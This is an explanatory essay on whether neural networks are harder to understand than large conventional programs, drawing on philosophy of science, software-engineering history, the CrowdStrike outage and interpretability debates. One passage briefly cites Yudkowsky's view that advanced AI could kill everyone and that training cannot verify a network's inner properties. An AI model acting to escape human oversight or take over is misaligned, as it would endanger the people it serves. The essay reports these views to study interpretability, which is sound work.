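# Are neural networks harder to understand than other large programs?

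## What it means to understand a program

The largest computer programs in use have millions of lines of code, far more than one person can keep in mind. Since the 2010s, a growing share of software has included neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from large collections of numbers set by training rather than from rules that somebody wrote. Computer scientists and philosophers often describe neural networks as opaque, meaning that an expert can inspect the whole of one and still be unable to explain its behaviour.

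Two claims about why neural networks are hard to understand are easily confused. The growth claim is that any program becomes too hard for people to understand once it is large enough. The special-case claim is that neural networks are hard to understand in some way that other programs of the same size are not. If growth alone explains the difficulty, a large neural network is roughly as hard to understand as a large operating system, and whatever helps people understand operating systems should also help with networks. If networks are a special case, those aids may not work for them.

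Neither claim means much without a definition of "understanding". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticized machine-learning papers for repeatedly calling some models interpretable without defining the word. He particularly questioned the common assertion that linear models, which add up weighted inputs, are interpretable and deep neural networks are not.

### From source code to trained weights

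People write programs as source code, which is text in a programming language such as Python, with readable words for operations and names the programmer chooses for quantities. A processor cannot execute this text directly, so another program, often a compiler, translates it into machine code, a long series of elementary operations such as "copy this number" or "jump to that instruction if the result was zero". Compiled code behaves the same way as the source, but the compiler usually discards the comments and many of the names because the processor does not need them.

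Such layers save programmers much work, but they also hide details. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) observes that the complex systems scientists depend on are often opaque in ways that nobody can fully eliminate. In one of its examples, a programmer calls a ready-made Python integration function and gets back a number, but the function treats her type of data differently than she assumes. She will not easily find the error by tracing her own code. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey found coding errors in standard cosmology software only when they implemented the same model in two packages and compared the results.

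From here on, "conventional program" means a program whose rules are written as explicit instructions in a programming language, whether by a person or an AI system.

A neural network computes in a more uniform way. Its building block, the unit, multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. In an example from the Stanford lecture slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models*, the inputs are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and the bias is 0.5. The sum is 0.87, so a ReLU unit would output 0.87. The outputs of one layer of units are the inputs of the next.

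A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights of a large network. It typically starts with random weights, runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and repeatedly shifts the weights slightly in a direction that reduces the error. According to Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks*, the human designer only has to find the right general family of functions and can leave the precise function to the learning process. The code for the network and its training can be short. Fewer than a hundred lines can define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and the trained network contains millions of weights. A neural network therefore consists of short, readable code and a long list of numbers that determines which of the possible functions the network computes.

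### One rule written three ways

Take a staircase lamp with a switch at the bottom and a switch at the top. The lamp should be on when exactly one of the two switches is up. Writing 1 for "up" and "on", and 0 for "down" and "off", a Python programmer could put the rule as an if-statement:

```
def staircase_lamp(bottom_switch, top_switch):
    if bottom_switch != top_switch:
        return 1
    else:
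        return 0
```

The sign `!=` means "is not equal to". A neural network with two ReLU units in the middle computes the same thing, with *a* for the bottom switch and *b* for the top one:

y = ReLU(a + b) − 2 · ReLU(a + b − 1)

There are only four possible inputs, so the four rows of the table below give the complete rule in columns *a*, *b* and *y*. The other two columns are for checking the network's arithmetic.

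| a | b | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(a + b − 1) | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 2·0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 2·0 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 2·0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2·1 = 0 |

The two middle units have jobs that are easy to describe. One counts the switches that are up, and the other counts how many are up beyond the first. The output is the first count minus twice the second. This fails without ReLU, because a plain weighted sum that gives 0 for no switches and 1 for either switch alone has to give 2 for both. The exercise set *Asst 5 Deep Feed Forward Networks* calculates that the best compromise for a plain weighted sum is 0.5 for all four inputs.

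The weights in this network are easy to read partly because a person picked them. The course text *Breaking Through* notes of its own network for this rule that someone who already knows the target function can design the weights by hand, whereas in 1969 nobody had a broadly effective way to find such weights automatically. Training won't necessarily produce round numbers or this particular solution. The network ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) gives the same four answers using one unit for "bottom up, top down" and one for the reverse. For a = 2 and b = 0, which is outside the table, the counting network outputs 0, the other network outputs 2, and the if-statement returns 1. A light switch has no position 2, but the example shows that programs can agree on every input anyone cares about while working in different ways.

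### Five abilities that go by one name

The most literal kind of understanding is the ability to follow the steps by hand. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. All three versions of the lamp rule meet this standard. "Reasonable" is subjective, but he suggests that human limits narrow the ambiguity to a few orders of magnitude, and that no type of model is automatically simulatable. A long enough list of rules, or a deep enough decision tree (a nest of if-statements), can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also separates the size of a model from the work needed to produce one answer. A balanced tree of yes-or-no questions with a million endpoints takes only about twenty questions to reach any endpoint, so a person could quickly check a single answer without ever understanding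 the whole tree.

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives a stricter standard. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every epistemically relevant element of it, roughly every element that bears on whether to trust the result. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys thought that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because the calculations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce. By this standard, the growth claim is true almost by definition for both weather simulations and neural networks, so the standard is poorly suited to distinguishing them.

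Humphreys defines opacity relative to a person, but not all opacity may work that way. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, points out that writers on AI use the word both for a property of the system and for the situation of the people dealing with it. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the observer's limits. If he is right, it is easier to defend the claim that neural networks are a special case, because limits on human patience and memory apply to every long program.

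Creel doubts that stepping through a program is the right test of understanding it. She argues that a calculation's speed does not matter, because people can examine it after it has finished. Length is a real obstacle, since checking some programs would take longer than a human life. But even someone who finished checking might not see how the steps combine to produce the result, or how much each one contributed. Humphreys himself quotes the physicist Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of tape, and people would still need a way to recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Tracing one path is not enough either. If bad input makes a program print an error message at once, anyone can follow that case, but doing so does not explain the rest of the program.

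Another way to understand a program is to know what each part is for. Lipton calls a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A node in a decision tree, for example, might pick out patients with blood pressure above some value. He warns that such explanations can be fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Creel uses "structural transparency" for something more demanding than knowing what the parts are for, which is knowing how the code, as written, produces the result, including how its components relate to each other. In ordinary software, an architecture diagram can provide much of this knowledge. She thinks a map of the components would not be enough for a deep network, because the components are tiny, simple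 and very numerous.

People also say they understand a program when they can predict what it will do with new inputs. The firmest basis for prediction is functional transparency, Creel's term for knowing the high-level rules, or algorithm, that the program carries out. A program can be written by people and still not be understood in this way. Creel's example is the climate model, to which scientists keep adding sub-models for oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation. They make the pieces fit with kludges, local fixes with no theoretical motivation, which may change the model's algorithm. People can also predict from experience alone, as any child who lives in the house can predict the lamp, but this is only safe for inputs like those already seen. Someone who had tried all four switch positions would not know what happens at a = 2.

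Often the question is just why a program gave a particular output on one occasion. For the lamp, the answer is that the bottom switch was up and the top one was down. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, calls a network inference-opaque when experts cannot give such answers, and training-opaque when they cannot say how the training data produced the weights. Sometimes the cause lies outside the code, which is why Creel adds run transparency, knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion with particular hardware and data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, and someone who understood the source code perfectly would not know from it that this had happened.

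Finally, understanding a program can mean knowing why it is the way it is. The lamp rule exists so that people can light the stairs from below and switch the light off again from above, but only the names in the if-statement hint at this purpose. The people who wrote a conventional program usually had reasons for writing it as they did. For a neural network, the nearest equivalent is an account of how training produced the weights. Lipton's "algorithmic transparency" concerns this kind of understanding. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but in 2016 he saw no comparable guarantee for deep networks. Creel notes that a machine-learning system involves at least two algorithms, the one that does the learning and the one that results from it. A person can know the first thoroughly and still have little idea how the second classifies an image.

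Which of these abilities matters depends on the person and the purpose. Maintainers of a large conventional program rarely hope to follow all its steps by hand. They need to know what its parts are for, what a change will do, and why earlier programmers did what they did. Complaints about neural networks mostly concern single outputs, and so do mathematical results on how hard explanations are to compute. In AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that combines neural networks with a search through possible moves, people can retrace the search behind a move more easily than they can explain the numbers that guide it. Researchers who look inside large language models, the networks behind chatbots, mostly want to know what the internal parts are for. A readable program that replaces a network on the same task should let people follow its steps and predict its results. Modular design lets people use a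 part if they know what it is for, even if they have never seen how it works. A formal proof lets people predict that one stated property will hold for every input the proof covers, but they may still not know why the program is built as it is.

### Renaming the variables

How much of the readability of conventional code is just a matter of well-chosen names? Here is the lamp program again with random names throughout:

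```
def f83(k, qz):
    if k != qz:
        return 1
    else:
        return 0
```

The comparison and the two branches are unchanged, so anyone who reads Python can still follow the steps, fill in the four rows, predict the result for any pair of inputs, and explain a given output ("k and qz were different"). But by Lipton's definition the program has lost at least some of its decomposability, because he requires the inputs themselves to be interpretable and says that anonymous ones disqualify a model. Readers also can't recover the program's purpose from these lines alone, since nothing in them refers to a staircase and the same code could compare two stored copies of a bit and raise an alarm when they disagree.

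A patient reader can repair part of the damage. Once they work out that `f83` returns 1 when exactly one input is on, they can give it a sensible name, which helps everywhere else `f83` appears. This would be slow and miserable work in a program of a million lines, but the reader would still have the divisions between functions, which functions call which, and the condition on each branch as guides.

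Renaming changes the network very little. Calling its inputs *k* and *qz* removes the reference to the staircase, but the two middle units never had names. A reader could label them "count" and "excess" only after doing the arithmetic. Renamed conventional code also lacks meaningful names, so missing names cannot by themselves make neural networks a special case. To be one, a trained network must also lack something that the renamed code keeps. The obvious candidate is parts that each do one identifiable job and have boundaries a reader can find. The lamp network has such parts, but it has only two middle units and a person chose its weights.

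## How large conventional programs outgrow their readers

Computer scientists were complaining about programs that nobody understood long before neural networks were common. One of the most forceful critics was Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT professor who had written ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what people typed. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) has a chapter called "Incomprehensible Programs". He was worried about conventional programs, so if he was right, a program can be incomprehensible even if it has no trained weights.

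### Patchworks without a theory

Weizenbaum had already made the core of the argument in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972). He did not object to programs that rest on an explicit theory, such as Mathlab, which did applied mathematics, or Dendral, which did chemistry. Programming errors aside, a user who thinks an answer from Mathlab is wrong is disagreeing with a piece of mathematics, which the user can check. The target-selection systems of the Vietnam War and the Pentagon's war games had no such theory behind them. Teams of programmers had pieced techniques together over many years until the systems worked, and most of the programmers had left by the time anyone used them. By then, he wrote, no single person or small team could understand the systems' inner workings.

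He concluded that decisions come to depend on rules that nobody knows explicitly, and that nobody can safely change those rules, because people who don't understand the system will probably break it if they modify it substantially. He thought some compilers and operating systems had already passed this point. He also quoted Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who granted that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but warned that they might do so only long after the machine had finished its task. Wiener's warning is a fair answer to Creel's point that speed does not matter because people can examine a calculation afterwards. A later examination is usually soon enough for a weather simulation, but it may not be for a missile warning.

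Buchanan (1976), who had worked on Dendral, agreed in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* that programs are hard to understand. He called this a great shortcoming but saw it as something to work on. He argued that a program becomes less dangerous if it can show its reasoning from problem to solution and answer questions about its assumptions. He also expected competent managers and doctors to learn the limits of their tools before using them.

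The fullest early treatment is Rosenberg's (1980) master's thesis, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, which Weizenbaum supervised. Rosenberg defined incomprehensibility as dependent on the context in which people use a system and the criteria by which they judge it, rather than as a property of the system alone. An airline reservation system may be clear to the clerk who uses it every day but incomprehensible to the analysts who have to modify it. She was most concerned with "functionally incomprehensible" systems, which people cannot understand in relation to the problems they believe those systems are solving.

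Rosenberg's definition also includes a system's designers, maintainers and users, along with their beliefs about what the system is for. She thought Butler Lampson's view was far too narrow. Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox, had said in a lecture that the source text completely defines a computer system, and he hoped to make systems clearer by giving that text more structure and recording every change to it. But a well-structured program can still solve the wrong problem, and nobody will discover that by reading it.

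Her central thesis links incomprehensibility to trust. People who cannot explain or trace what a system does can either redo its work themselves or accept its output, and time and money push them towards accepting it. She quotes John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, who remarked that a well-paid employee cannot afford to spend a week doing by hand what a computer does in five minutes. She replied that unjustified dependence on the output is unacceptable in military command, for instance. Users then go from relying on the system to trusting it without grounds. Responsibility also becomes harder to assign, since a system that grew over many years has no identifiable author to answer for it.

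Neither Weizenbaum nor Rosenberg thought size alone was to blame, though. Rosenberg's example of a system people could understand was MACSYMA, an extremely large MIT program for solving problems in the integral calculus. Users who know calculus can predict its answers and notice its mistakes without reading any of its code. She quotes a 1979 lecture in which Weizenbaum, the best-known early source for the growth claim, said that "incomprehensibility is not a necessary property of even huge computer systems", provided the systems are models of robust theories. Rosenberg admits that although users who know calculus can tell when an answer is wrong, the person who has to repair the fault must still go into code that may be largely incomprehensible.

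### Branches, hidden state and interactions

Branching is the easiest to quantify of the ways growth makes a program harder to read. An if-statement sends the program down one of two paths. Two if-statements in a row, whose conditions can come out in any combination, allow four paths, and *n* of them allow 2ⁿ. Thirty allow 1,073,741,824 paths, which a tester trying a thousand a second would finish in about twelve and a half days. A hundred, which a program of one or two thousand lines can easily contain, allow about 1.27 × 10³⁰ paths, and testing them all at a billion a second would take some 40 trillion years.

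John Symons and Jack Horner argued in *Software Intensive Science* (2014) that scientists cannot characterise a long program's errors with the statistical methods they use for other instruments, because nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of the paths through it. They argued that any science that depends on such programs has the same problem.

The count is correct, but a reader may not have to check every path. Suppose a program has thirty if-statements, each of which fills in one box on a form and reads no other box. The program has more than a billion paths, yet a reader can understand it completely by checking each statement separately, which takes sixty cases in all. The number of paths becomes a real obstacle when the effects of the branches combine, so that what one branch does depends on what earlier ones did.

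Branches usually come to depend on each other through state, the information a program keeps from one moment to the next. The staircase lamp in the previous section had none, since the positions of the two switches settled whether it was on. Many stairwells have a push-button and a timer instead:

```
lamp_on = False

def press_button():
    global lamp_on
    lamp_on = not lamp_on

def timer_runs_out():
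    global lamp_on
    lamp_on = False
```

The word `global` lets a function change a variable that it shares with others, and `not` swaps true and false. The call `press_button()` now switches the lamp on at some times and off at others, and a reader who sees it elsewhere in the program cannot tell which without knowing what happened before. One such variable is harmless, but forty on/off variables have about 1.1 trillion possible states, most of which a given program may never reach. Databases add far more states, and Rosenberg noted that it is often hard to say where the program ends and the database begins.

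The two functions can also interfere with each other. Someone on the stairs presses the button to turn the lamp off, but the timer turned it off a fraction of a second earlier, so the press turns it on again. Each function works as intended, and the fault appears only when the press comes just after the timer runs out. Ten functions that share a variable form 45 pairs that might interact like this, and a thousand form 499,500, not counting groups of three or more.

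Weizenbaum (1975) wrote that when programmers build a system without a general theory of the whole, it becomes a more or less chaotic collection of subsystems. People can discover how one subsystem affects another only piecemeal and by experiment. The programmer spends part of the time adding features and the rest trying to work out why the existing ones misbehave.

### Patches, and the people who leave

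Programs in use often change before anyone can finish studying them. Minsky (1967), in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas*, described how programmers lose their understanding of their own programs. His example is a program for the puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. If the program lets a missionary get eaten, the person in charge can either study it thoroughly and fix the underlying problem, or add a rule that describes the bad situation, as best they can guess it, and forbids the move. Adding the rule is quicker. After enough such rules, the programmer loses track of the details and hopes, rather than knows, that the program will work. Minsky expected this to get much worse once several programmers were independently adding advice to one program.

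Rosenberg found ordinary workplace reasons for choosing the quick fix. Managers want low costs and users want the system back. Tracking down a difficult bug is interesting, and it may show that the program needed a different organisation from the start. But reorganising a program already in use is tedious and expensive. Companies also tended to give coders narrow tasks and discourage them from asking how the pieces fitted together. By the time trouble appeared, the people who had made the original decisions were working on something else.

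Meir Lehman and Laszlo Belady studied successive releases of IBM's operating system OS/360, and Lehman turned such observations into what he called laws of software evolution. The law of continuing change holds that people must keep adapting a program used in the real world, or it becomes steadily less satisfactory. The law of increasing complexity holds that a program grows more complex as it changes unless somebody works to prevent it. A later addition, the law of conservation of familiarity, holds that developers and users must keep their mastery of the system. Growing too fast erodes that understanding, so the amount added per release should stay roughly constant on average over the system's life.

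These are generalisations from case histories, and the last one has not held up well. Michael Godfrey and Qiang Tu's *Evolution in Open Source Software* (2000) measured the growth of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and found that it was speeding up. Much of the new code consisted of drivers, which let the kernel work with particular devices and have little to do with one another. A developer can ignore drivers for other people's hardware, so a program can apparently grow quickly without its developers losing the familiarity they need, as long as the growth is in parts they can ignore.

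In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, which disappears when they leave, and that the text of the program is secondary. People who have the theory can explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world and why that part is the way it is, and they can see how to fit a new demand into the existing design. Naur did not think they could write all of this down.

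Naur's main evidence was a compiler that one group had written and a second group wanted to extend for a slightly larger programming language. The second group had the full annotated code, extensive documentation and advice from the first group. Even so, several of its proposals ignored facilities already in the design and added patches that would have destroyed its simplicity. The first group saw the problem at once and suggested simple alternatives. Years later other programmers took over the compiler without that help, and Naur reports that the original structure was still visible but that shapeless additions had made it useless. He called a program dead once the team holding its theory had broken up, and he thought nobody could rebuild the theory from documentation alone.

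Naur's example is a single case, reported by someone defending a thesis, and many programmers have taken over strangers' code and kept it working. They may not recover the builders' reasons, but they can form their own theory of the program that is good enough for the next change. The example is more convincing as an explanation of why such additions are so often clumsy, since the second group could read every line and still didn't know which changes would suit the design.

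### Complexity that belongs to the problem

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of OS/360, argued in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that better tools could not remove all of this difficulty, because some of it comes from what the program has to do. He called this essential complexity. Payroll software for fifty tax jurisdictions, for example, has to contain the rules of all fifty, whatever language it is written in. Brooks called the rest accidental complexity, which comes from the means of writing the program, such as a language that makes programmers keep track of memory locations by hand.

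Brooks supported his scepticism by calculating that if accidental difficulties took up half of all programming effort, removing them all would only double productivity. A tenfold gain would require them to take up at least nine tenths of the effort, and he thought that earlier advances, especially high-level languages, had already dealt with the worst of them. His argument depends on his guess about how much effort is accidental, and accidental difficulties are harder to separate from essential ones in practice than in theory. For example, a rule that looks essential may survive only because an older program needed it.

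He also argued that much of the complexity in software is arbitrary, because programs have to conform to human institutions and to other programs, which different people designed at different times. Physicists deal with complicated things too, but they can hope to understand them through unifying principles. The difference helps explain why MACSYMA was an exception. The rules of integral calculus, unlike those of a bank, follow from a small number of principles, so someone who has learned them can predict much of the program's behaviour.

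Rosenberg describes how the designers of a Bank of America system discovered in the late 1960s that no organised body of rules covered the whole business of banking. Staff had handled unusual transactions informally, often case by case, and this worked well enough that the bank had never needed a written policy. The designers had to supply rules for the computer, and banking itself changed as standard decisions replaced personal ones. A reader of the finished code could not derive those rules from any general theory of banking and would have to learn them one at a time.

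### How much there is to read

The Linux kernel passed 40 million lines early in 2025, counting comments and blank lines. One person reading carefully, at 200 lines an hour, would need 200,000 hours to read it, or about 111 years of full-time work. Thousands of changes would arrive every month during that time. The total overstates the difficulty, since more than half of the code is drivers and any one computer uses only a small part of it. The driver for AMD's graphics chips has several million lines, but most are machine-generated lists of hardware addresses that nobody needs to read in full.

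Programmers spend much of their day trying to understand software, even on smaller projects. Xin Xia and colleagues, in *Measuring Program Comprehension* (2018), recorded 3,148 working hours of computer activity by 78 professional developers on seven projects. They estimated that the developers spent about 58% of their time on comprehension, much of it outside the code editor, in web browsers and documents. Senior developers spent a smaller share than junior ones. The recordings could not show what anyone was thinking, so the exact percentage depends on how the researchers classified the activity. Still, the estimate suggests that conventional code takes substantial work to understand, even for people who can read the language.

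### Twenty values and a rule for the twenty-first

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals and banks. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. CrowdStrike published the chain of causes the following month in its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis*.

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of an attack. Part of it is conventional code that customers install, and part is data files with rules for spotting particular kinds of attack, which the company can send out much faster. In February 2024 the company added a category of rule for attacks that misuse the channels programs on the same computer use to exchange data. The category's definition listed 21 input fields, but the code that fed these rules supplied only 20 values.

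This did no harm for months because the early rules had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the twenty-first field, so the software never needed to read the missing value. The tests also used a wildcard there. A separate program that checked new rule files before release was based on the definition and designed on the assumption that 21 values would be present.

One of the new rules in the July update required a specific value in the twenty-first field. The software had a list of only twenty values and no check on its length, so it tried to read past the end of the list into other memory. Falcon runs inside the Windows kernel, where an invalid memory access brings down the whole computer, so the machines crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. It had sent the file to customers everywhere at once instead of trying it on a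 small group first.

Any competent programmer can follow this story without advanced mathematics. The failure required a mismatch between two parts, a path that no test had taken, and a data file that triggered the dormant fault. Lampson's view that the source text completely defines a system fits this case poorly, because the same code ran without trouble on 18 July. It is also hard to identify one faulty line, since listing 20 fields in the definition, supplying 21 from the code, or checking the length of the list would each have prevented the crash.

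### Does anybody need the whole?

CrowdStrike's engineers found the cause without having to understand all of Falcon or Windows. Defenders of conventional software can fairly say that nobody needs to understand a whole program. When something fails, an engineer can trace the symptom to a part, and someone who knows that part can find the fault. Programmers make this possible by dividing systems into parts and hiding each part's inner workings from the others.

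Weizenbaum accepted much of this. Natalie, a programmer and his grandchild, quotes his statement in the 1976 book that understanding always means understanding at a certain level. An actuary uses mathematical tools without knowing their foundations, and people who count out change rarely know the axioms of arithmetic. Since we all rely, as he wrote, on subroutines whose behaviour we believe we know and whose details we seldom think about, it would be odd to demand more of programmers.

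The history of Linux also counts against his prediction that systems too large for one person to understand would become immune to change and could only grow. Its developers publish a new version every nine or ten weeks, typically with more than ten thousand changes. They also remove code, as in 2018, when a single release dropped support for eight processor families. The project keeps a file listing who is responsible for each part of the kernel, and those people review changes to their parts. Nobody understands the whole kernel, but a large group changes it safely most of the time.

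But dividing the work among experts can miss faults in the interactions between parts. In the lamp program, an expert on the button and an expert on the timer could each inspect their own function and truthfully report that it was correct, so somebody has to look at both to find the fault. Tracing also begins after something has gone wrong, which is Wiener's point again. CrowdStrike's account explains its crash well, but the crash had already happened on millions of machines.

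People may not read code even when they can. Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, came from a missing length check in code that anyone could download. The mistake was easy to explain once found, but it went unnoticed in released versions for about two years, until 2014. It let attackers read passwords and keys from the memory of servers.

### When no person wrote the code

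The defence depends on someone knowing the part, and that is less certain when AI systems write the code. A person can in principle still read what they write, because it is conventional code. In *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code it merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is the company's own figure, and it measures who wrote the code, not how well anybody understood it.

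Before AI systems wrote code, writing a piece of code usually gave at least one person a working knowledge of it, though that knowledge faded and the person might change jobs. A person who accepts code from an AI system hasn't gone through that process. If Naur was right, this person starts in the position of the second compiler group, except that there may be no first group to ask. Natalie makes a similar argument from Weizenbaum's book, where he wrote that people program, as they write, to come to understand, because a computer exposes vague ideas. On this view, people who hand over the programming also give up one of the main ways of finding out that they haven't understood the problem.

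Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested part of this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 mostly junior software developers to complete short tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the ideas they had just used. Those with the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those without it, and the gap was widest on questions about finding bugs. The group with the assistant finished slightly sooner, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

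How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Participants who left the coding to it did poorly on the quiz, while some who asked it to explain concepts, or asked about code it had written, did about as well as participants who didn't have it. But each of these groups had only a few people, and participants chose how to work, so the more curious or able ones may have asked more questions. The exercise also took about an hour and involved an unfamiliar library, so we can't infer much from it about an experienced engineer reviewing AI-written changes to a system she has maintained for ten years.

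The volume of AI-written code may be a bigger problem than its authorship. If an AI system writes 10,000 lines in an afternoon, a reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour needs fifty hours to read them, and must also check how the new code interacts with the old. A team can review less carefully, rely more on automatic tests, or have another AI system review the code. Tests catch many mistakes, but the CrowdStrike update had passed its automatic checks, which shared a false assumption with the rules they were checking.

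AI-written code is still readable. When it fails, an engineer can rerun it, inspect the variables and follow the branches back to where the error began, with help from an AI system if she likes. She may have to learn how that part of the program works while she debugs it, because nobody learned it when the code was written.

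## What makes a neural network hard to understand

An engineer can trace a neural network step by step, as she can conventional code, because a computer can print every multiplication and addition that produced an output. But when the output is wrong, she can rarely point to one step as the mistake. People who write about AI disagree about why. Some blame the number of weights, some the lack of names for the parts, and some the fact that nobody designed those parts. Others think networks are hard to understand because they have learned about a complicated world, and that any program containing as much knowledge would be just as hard to read.

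### Inscrutable matrices

Eliezer Yudkowsky's phrase "giant inscrutable matrices" appears in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and the weights between two layers of a network form one. Written as numbers, the staircase-lamp network consists of a two-by-two matrix of ones, the biases 0 and −1, the output weights 1 and −2, and an output bias of 0. A reader who had only those nine numbers would need to do some arithmetic to find out that the network tests whether exactly one switch is up, and large language models have billions of such numbers.

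Yudkowsky also complains that training works on a network's outward behaviour, and that he knows of no general way to put a particular inner property into a network or to check that it is there. He expects a network's contents to be alien, and thinks that even someone who could interpret the numbers in GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, would very likely find concepts that don't translate into human ones.

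In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, contrasts neural networks with ordinary software. He writes that a food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a person programmed it to, but when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chooses one word over another. He borrows his colleague Chris Olah's line that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Gardeners pick the species, water, light and trellis, but they can't predict the plant's exact shape. Developers likewise pick the architecture, the kind of data and the training algorithm, and the mechanisms inside the network emerge from these.

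Ordinary software can also do things nobody programmed it to do. Nobody at CrowdStrike programmed Falcon to cause the crash of July 2024. One of Amodei's footnotes lists cellular automata among the things people understand in principle but not in detail. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all follow one short rule, and the people who wrote the rule can still be unable to predict what the grid will do. But each piece of code behind the CrowdStrike crash had an author with some reason for writing it that way, and engineers could ask whether the reason was good. A weight in a neural network has its value because a very large number of small adjustments left it there.

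Parts of a neural network that nobody designed can still work in familiar ways. Amodei describes a unit in a vision network that detects cars partly by checking for wheels underneath.

### The diagram without its labels

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the common belief that systems based on logic, probability or causal diagrams are easy to interpret and neural networks are not. He starts with an easy-to-follow diagram of five boxes joined by arrows, in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In the diagram, the season affects how likely it is to rain and how likely somebody is to turn on the sprinkler. Either rain or the sprinkler can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery.

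Wentworth argues that the model seems clear mostly because of the words in its boxes. The mathematics never uses those words, so a program that runs the model behaves the same with any others. The same boxes and arrows could describe his sleep, with the season affecting room temperature and exercise, both affecting how well he sleeps, and sleep affecting his productivity the next day. If he replaces the words with random strings, the model has the same content but looks much less clear.

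Wentworth thinks interpretability is about connecting a model's internals to things in the world, though he accepts that the diagram was never meant to do this. A researcher who finds a unit that responds reliably and specifically to trees has interpreted that unit. To do the same for the diagram, she would have to ignore the labels and work out what each box corresponds to, which looks like the same problem. Keeping the labels doesn't help much, because she would still have to check that a box marked "tree" tracks trees. He even suggests we are lucky that networks are becoming the dominant approach, because their parts have no labels that could make people think they know more than they do.

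In a comment on the post, he extended the argument to large programs written by people. Their variables also stop matching what they are supposed to represent, and he thought many ordinary bugs were of this kind. The push-button lamp program could fail this way. Its variable `lamp_on` is meant to record whether the stairs are lit, but if the bulb burns out, the variable can be true while the stairs are dark.

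But as with the renamed lamp code, random names do less damage than this argument suggests, because they leave the structure, here the arrows, intact. Suppose each of the five boxes has two possible values. Listing the probability of every combination takes 31 numbers (2⁵ − 1), but the diagram needs only 11: one for the season, two each for rain and the sprinkler, four for wetness and two for slipperiness. It needs fewer because some arrows are missing. For example, no arrow runs from the season to slipperiness, so once a reader knows whether the pavement is wet, knowing the season doesn't improve her estimate of whether it is slippery. She can use that fact even if the boxes are called `k` and `qz`.

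One commenter gave a similar example from code. A reviewer may recognise that an unlabelled stretch of a program computes a Fourier transform, a standard way of splitting a signal into frequencies, and replace it with a library call without learning what the signal is. She understands the algorithm, which Creel calls functional transparency, without relating the code to anything in the world.

### Traces, anchors and numbers of parts

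Other commenters thought Wentworth was overlooking advantages of the older methods. A researcher in program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, argued that being able to trace a decision through a decision tree is already better than what a neural network offers. Someone else had asked about a decision tree that imitated GPT-3. Its individual decisions would be traceable, but nobody could predict what it would do in a new situation without running it, especially if it worked through problems step by step and fed its own output back in. The program-synthesis researcher replied that the same criticism applies to any large software system. They can both be right, because explaining one output and predicting new ones are different abilities. A bank that has to explain why it refused a loan could use the trace, provided people can understand the conditions along it.

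In a hand-built system, an engineer decides what each variable means. For example, she sets "season" from a calendar and "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. A network trained for accuracy may learn to override the valve sensor when other inputs suggest that the sensor is broken. This can make the network more reliable, but it also makes it harder to tell what the network's internal "sprinkler" variable represents or when it will disagree with the sensor.

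Another commenter imagined a crude tree detector that looks for green pixels. It fails in deciduous woods in winter, but anyone who reads the code can predict this, so the commenter called it interpretable though not robust. Wentworth replied that he would call it uninterpretable, because it is a mistake to interpret it as a tree detector. They disagree partly about what "interpretable" means. The label "tree detector" is misleading, but readers can tell this from the code because its mechanism is clear. If they couldn't understand the code, they might not discover the problem until the detector failed in winter.

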